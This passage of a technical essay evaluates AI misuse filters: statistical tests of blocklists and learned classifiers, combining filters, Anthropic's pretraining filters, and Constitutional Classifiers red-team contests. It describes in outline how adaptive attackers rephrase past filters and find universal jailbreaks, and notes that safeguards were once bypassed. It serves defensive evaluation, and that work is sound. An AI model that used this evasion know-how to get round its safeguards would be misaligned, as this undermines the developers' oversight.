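The recalibrated blocklist's Brier score is 0.00076 better than the learned filter's. Because both filters scored the same requests, a *paired test* is the appropriate way to check whether that difference could be due to chance. The test subtracts the blocklist's penalty from the learned filter's for each request. The 10,000 differences average 0.00076 and have a standard deviation of 0.061, so the standard error is 0.061/√10,000 = 0.00061.

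The 95% confidence interval is 0.00076 ± 1.96 × 0.00061, or −0.0004 to 0.0020. It includes zero, so the test doesn't establish that the blocklist is better. If the average difference stayed the same, the developer would need about 2.5 times as much data, or 25,000 requests including 250 misuse requests, for it to be significant at the 5% level. A new sample of that size would still have only about a 50% chance of giving a significant result, because the measured difference could be smaller by chance. An 80% chance would take about 52,000 requests.

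Pairing reduces the standard error because some requests are hard for both filters. If the developer had tested each filter on a separate set of 10,000 requests, the standard error would have been 0.00095, and each filter would have needed 2.4 times as many requests to match the paired test's precision.

The same calculation for other measures gives the following results, in points per 10,000 requests.

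| Measure | Better filter | Lead | Standard error | Data needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, recalibrated | Blocklist | 7.6 | 6.1 | 2.5 times as much |
| Logarithmic, recalibrated | Learned filter | 73 | 32 | Already enough |
| Cost at θ = 0.50 | Blocklist | 12.5 | 4.5 | Already enough |
| Cost at θ = 0.10 | Learned filter | 5.5 | 5.7 | 4.2 times as much |

For the cost at 0.50, the test counts which filter was wrong in each of the 81 disagreements. The learned filter was wrong in 53 and the blocklist in 28. If the filters were equally good, a split this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. The developer should choose the measure in advance, because someone who ran all four tests in the table could report a significant win for either filter.

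These standard errors assume the requests are independent, but misuse requests often aren't. In the Twitter dataset that Wiegand and colleagues criticised, a single author wrote 99% of the racist tweets, so a test on them mostly measures how well a filter recognises that person. Suppose the 100 misuse requests in the example came from 20 attackers who each sent five nearly identical ones. The standard error of the Brier difference would roughly double, to 0.0013, and the developer would need about 11 times as much data, instead of 2.5 times.

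One remedy is to estimate the standard error by resampling whole attackers rather than single requests. For requests in time order, Serafini and colleagues suggest the Diebold–Mariano test, which allows for correlation among the score differences.

### Scores for very rare misuse

Serafini and colleagues also show that a test often can't distinguish two forecasts when events are rare. They considered 10,000 map cells, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an earthquake, and two forecasts, one giving the true probability and the other a third of it. With about ten earthquakes expected, the confidence interval for the difference in scores would include zero 79% of the time under the Brier score and 70% under the logarithmic score, leaving no preference for either forecast. The wrong forecast would win less than 0.1% of the time under either score. If misuse were as rare as those earthquakes, a test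 of 10,000 requests would usually fail to separate two filters whose probabilities differed by a factor of three. A developer can calculate how often a test would be inconclusive before paying for any labels.

In a more realistic simulation, where the cells had different probabilities, the usual interval based on a normal distribution was reliable for the logarithmic score but not for the Brier score. The shared example has 100 misuse requests, which makes the normal approximation safer, but resampling the requests would be a sensible check.

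Stephen Jewson, in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues against using the Brier score for rare events because it under-penalizes forecasts that are too low, as described earlier. If an event has a 1 in 10 chance of happening, for example, a forecast of 0 scores better on average than a forecast of 1 in 4. Jewson considers the forecast of 0 a disaster because it rules out something that happens fairly often, while the other forecast is only too high. He would rank forecasts by likelihood, the probability they gave to everything that happened, which produces the same ranking as the logarithmic score.

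Jewson appeals openly to intuition, and whether that intuition is right depends on the developer's threshold. Suppose a request has a 10% chance of being misuse. A score of 0 leads developers with thresholds below 0.10 to allow the request when they should block it. A score of 0.25 leads developers with thresholds between 0.10 and 0.25 to block it when they should allow it. The Brier score ranks 0 as better because it weights all thresholds equally and the second range is wider. For a developer guarding against biological weapons, whose threshold is probably far below 0.10, only the score of 0 leads to the wrong decision, so Jewson's objection holds. For a developer with a threshold of 0.20, only the score of 0.25 does, so the Brier score ranks the two correctly.

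Jewson's criticism concerns users who don't yet know what decisions they will make. If they expect to act on small risks, the logarithmic score is the better choice, but their results will depend more on a few labels. One benign request wrongly marked as misuse in the learned filter's lowest group adds 7.4 points to the filter's logarithmic total of 258 but only 1 point to its Brier total of 62.

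## Filters used together and users who adapt

A developer can use a blocklist and a learned filter together, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they used the learned filter to review what the blocklist caught. Someone who already runs one filter needs to know how much adding another would improve the results, and scoring each filter separately doesn't measure that.

### What a second filter adds

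*Added value* is how much a proper score falls when the second filter's output is used along with the first's. To calculate it for the shared example, an analyst treats each of the eight combinations of blocklist decision and learned-filter score as a separate output, then recalibrates them all.

| Learned filter's score | Blocked: misuse / all | Probability | Passed: misuse / all | Probability |
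|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 35 / 37 | 0.946 | 25 / 63 | 0.397 |
| 0.10 | 8 / 9 | 0.889 | 12 / 191 | 0.063 |
| 0.01 | 5 / 6 | 0.833 | 10 / 1,494 | 0.0067 |
| 0.0006 | 2 / 3 | 0.667 | 3 / 8,197 | 0.0004 |

The combined filters have a Brier score of 0.0044, compared with 0.0054 for the recalibrated blocklist and 0.0062 for the learned filter. Per 10,000 requests, adding the blocklist to the learned filter lowers the total Brier score by 18 points, and adding the learned filter to the blocklist lowers it by 11. The combined logarithmic total is 189, compared with 331 for the blocklist and 258 for the learned filter. The blocklist alone has the better Brier score and the learned filter alone has the better logarithmic score, but the combination is much better than either filter under both rules.

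These probabilities are scored on the same requests they were estimated from, so adding a second filter can never appear to make the score worse. Even a filter that blocked requests at random would lower the learned filter's Brier total by about 0.3 points on average, which is tiny compared with 18. Taking the eight probabilities from an earlier batch of the same size would add only about 0.8 points. The small groups are a bigger worry for the logarithmic score. Only three blocked requests fall in the lowest band, so an earlier batch could easily give that group a probability of 1, the same risk as with a rule that has never been wrong. Giving all blocks one probability, 0.909, and splitting only the passes by score avoids most of this risk and makes the totals barely worse, at 43.8 and 191.

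Treating the two filters as independent evidence gives the wrong combined probabilities. The blocklist flags 50% of misuse and 0.05% of benign requests, so if the filters were independent, a block would multiply the odds of misuse by 990 and raise a score of 0.60 to above 0.999. The true probability is 0.946, because the blocklist flags 5% of benign requests with that score, about a hundred times its usual rate. Requests that cause a false alarm in one filter are more likely to cause one in the other.

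A weak filter can help a lot if it catches what the other filter misses. Suppose a short list caught only ten requests, all of them misuse that the learned filter had scored at 0.01, and raised no false alarms. On its own, after recalibration, the list would have a Brier total of 89.2, not much better than the constant forecast's 99.0. Combining it with the learned filter would still lower the learned filter's total by 9.9 points. If the full blocklist's 55 blocks had all fallen in the learned filter's top group, adding the blocklist would have lowered that total by only 11.7 points, even though it catches five times as many misuse requests as the short list.

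How much using both filters improves decisions depends on the threshold. At θ = 0.50, every combination in the table that the blocklist blocks is above the threshold and every one it passes is below, so the best policy is to follow the blocklist, and the learned filter adds nothing. At θ = 0.10, the developer should also block the 63 requests that the learned filter scored at 0.60 and the blocklist passed. This reduces the loss to 26.8, compared with 40.0 for the learned filter alone and 45.5 for the blocklist alone.

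That means blocking whatever either filter would block, which is a common way to combine filters but can easily make results worse. Blocking those 63 requests would add 25 hits and 38 false alarms, raising the blocklist's loss at θ = 0.50 from 27.5 to 34.0.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) measured a combination of this kind, a filter called Jev in front of a model that already refused some requests. Adding the filter reduced the number of harmful prompts answered from 527 to 17 out of 720, but increased the number of safe prompts refused from 3 to 27 out of 250. (One of the original three was a harmless answer that a keyword-based detector had miscounted as a refusal.) If the same rates held at a base rate of 1%, the filter would cause about 13 false alarms for every miss it prevented. That ratio is probably too pessimistic, because the safe prompts came from XSTest and resemble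 dangerous ones.

A filter with very few false alarms is therefore a natural addition to another filter, even if it misses a lot. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) makes this point about a guardrail that wrongly blocked 0.1% of benign medical questions, calling it attractive as an add-on rather than a primary defence. The blocklist in the shared example has half that false-alarm rate.

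Agreement with an existing filter is a poor measure of what a new filter adds. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags. This measure counts any misuse that only the new method catches as a false positive. Yet Anthropic says the method has revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed, which is the best reason to run it.

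### Anthropic's pretraining filters

The most direct published test of adding a list to a learned filter is in Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested six methods of scoring documents in order to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. The methods included language models prompted or fine-tuned to apply written rules, a simple classifier based on pairs of words, and a list of named entities. The list was used to score each document by how densely the listed names occurred in it, rather than only to block or pass it.

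Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they generated synthetic ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered harmless science questions from one public benchmark, and a version without safety training answered harmful questions from another. On these documents, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best F1 score, 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model came next with 0.94. They left the named-entity list out of this comparison because they had designed it to catch only part of the harm.

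They then trained language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. To keep the amount of data equal, they drew the filtered set from a larger pool. Filtering with the fine-tuned classifier alone cut accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so this removed a third of the accuracy above chance. There was no significant loss on the harmless tests.

Adding the named-entity list gave no consistent improvement. Chen and colleagues suggest that the classifier already caught much of what the list would have caught, which could happen even if the list were very precise. The list may also have removed dangerous details that the multiple-choice questions didn't cover, in which case the test couldn't have measured that benefit.

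The prompted classifier did worse. It had ranked first on the synthetic documents, with an F1 lead of 0.02, but adding it as a second step slightly raised the trained models' harmful knowledge compared with no filtering. That lead was therefore no basis for choosing a filter. Chen and colleagues think real training documents differed too much from the synthetic ones. The reversal is surprising because the questions behind the synthetic documents came from the same two benchmarks that they used to test the trained models.

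### Scoring a list only on the harm it covers

Leaving the named-entity list out of the F1 comparison was reasonable, since a list of weapons-related names shouldn't lose points for missing harms it was never meant to catch. But the comparison then gave no information about the list. The alternative is to score both filters only on weapons-related content.

Suppose 60 of the 100 misuse requests in the shared example involve the kind of harm the blocklist was written for, including all 50 it caught. Of the other 40, the learned filter scored 20 at 0.60, 10 at 0.10, eight at 0.01 and two at 0.0006. The Brier totals change considerably depending on how those 40 requests are treated.

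| Treatment of the other 40 misuse requests | 0/1-coded blocklist | Learned filter |
|---|---|---|
| Count as misuse | 55.0 | 61.8 |
| Leave out | 15.0 | 40.7 |
| Count as benign | 15.0 | 48.0 |

Counting the 40 cases of real misuse as benign is the least fair option, because it penalizes the learned filter for detecting them. Leaving them out is better for judging whether the list catches what it was written to catch, but a developer who relied on that result and ran only the list would let all 40 through.

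A narrow scope is also easy to abuse, because developers who define it after seeing the results can include only what the blocklist caught. They need to write the definition before the test. Anthropic has published a scope definition for the classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5 against cyberattacks. It lists what they should block, such as ransomware, and what is out of scope, such as game cheating and scams that involve no malware.

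### Users who respond to the filter

An average over a fixed test set estimates how a filter will do on similar requests. But people trying to misuse a model see what the filter blocks and try something else, so their requests depend on the filter and don't stay similar to those in the test set.

A filter can block most attacks in a synthetic test and still fail against users who adapt to it. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, learned filters trained on examples generated from written rules, are an example. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that without the classifiers, 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) succeeded. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers cut that to 4.4%, but that someone in a public contest still found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that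 works across many questions.

A 4.4% success rate per attempt is less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, the attacker would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 16 tries. Real attempts aren't independent. A blocklist that blocks a request will block it every time it is resent, but an attacker who finds wording that passes can reuse it indefinitely and share it.

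Adaptation also biases comparisons on live traffic against whichever filter is in use. Suppose the company deploys the blocklist, and half of the 50 misuse requests it used to catch now avoid the listed terms. Its coded Brier total rises from 55 to 80. The learned filter, running silently on the same traffic, might keep its total of 61.8 and look clearly better, but nobody has tried to evade it yet because it hasn't blocked anyone.

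Hiding what the filter has caught is one way to slow adaptation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), reports that when Anthropic tried using self-assessment to block requests live, attackers' success fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could see which requests triggered it and rephrase them. Anthropic instead runs it in the background and groups its flags by customer every night. A filter's usefulness can therefore depend heavily on what users see, even when its score on a fixed test set stays the same.

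Grouping flags also makes it possible to credit a filter for recognizing a pattern across requests. A customer might split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent, and a score averaged over single requests gives no credit for detecting this. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a product meant to find misuse spread across many requests.

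### How Anthropic judged Constitutional Classifiers++

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) evaluated their newer classifiers without a proper score. They generally set thresholds so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of conversations from WildChat. This needs no labels and makes different classifiers equally inconvenient for ordinary users. They then measured the share of production traffic that each system flagged, and they paid outsiders to attack each system.

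The attackers had to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Production traffic flagged | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
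| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Unlike a fixed test set, this test includes people who learn from each failure, but its results are noisy. If the final system and the previous generation were equally easy to break, there would still be about a 15% chance that the final system had at most one of their 14 vulnerabilities. So the counts alone don't establish that the final system is more robust.

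For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues also changed the conditions by replacing four of the eight questions, giving attackers sample questions with marking guides, and raising the rewards for broad attacks. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, which would count in the newer systems' favour. Experts outside the contest did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort. The rate per query also depends on how people attack, since thousands of careless attempts make a filter look stronger. An alternative is to measure the time a jailbreak takes. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that, for some kinds of request, one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other.

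Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but in the paper it is the share of all production queries that were flagged. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 0.05%. The figure doesn't measure the hit rate, since even a filter that flagged nothing would have a low flag rate, namely zero.

The final system combines a linear probe with a separate classifier. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic on to the classifier, and the system then uses a weighted average of their outputs to decide. On about 7,000 earlier attack conversations, combining the probe with the classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, whose scores were more similar to each other. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the test data, which inflates the result, although equal weights did almost as well.

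The flag rate and the vulnerability rate don't measure how much harm a successful attack enables. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks grades each one on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond those tools gets the lowest grade, no matter how reliably it works.

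### Running costs, delay, audits and updates

A developer can add running costs to the cost of errors if both are measured in money. Suppose a miss costs $90 and a false alarm $10, so θ is 0.10. Adding the learned filter to the blocklist then saves $1,870 per 10,000 requests, so the filter is worth running if it costs less than about 19 cents per request. Adding the blocklist to the learned filter saves about 13 cents per request, far more than matching a list of terms is likely to cost.

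Running costs can rule out the filter with the best score. Chen and colleagues couldn't afford to scan a whole training set with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they used the small fine-tuned model instead. String matching was the cheapest of their methods. Some learned filters also need little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion. The probe needs so few because the main model has already computed the activations.

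Delay matters mainly for live requests. A filter that runs only on the complete answer has more text to work with, but the user may have already read it. Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers check the answer as the model writes it, so they have to score unfinished text. A test that scores only complete conversations would miss that difficulty.

A blocklist is easier to audit than a learned filter. Its owner can tell a user which entry caused a block, and a reviewer can read every entry before it takes effect. A learned filter's score doesn't come with a reason. Claude's self-assessments include a one-sentence explanation, which may help a reviewer but isn't guaranteed to describe what produced the flag. The difference is smaller for filters trained from written rules, because a reviewer can read the rules, though they don't determine exactly what the filter will do.

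Updating a blocklist can take minutes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a quick update to a learned filter. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and within three weeks of the model's launch Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests. Like a blocklist's hit rate on the incidents that inspired it, the 99% doesn't show how well the filter catches other attacks. But a retrained classifier may also catch variations, whereas a new blocklist term catches only text that contains it. Narrowing a learned filter can be slow. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for its biology classifier, producing new training data and retraining it.

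Any score also applies only when the filter is switched on. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through even when the classifier itself worked. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's biology classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.
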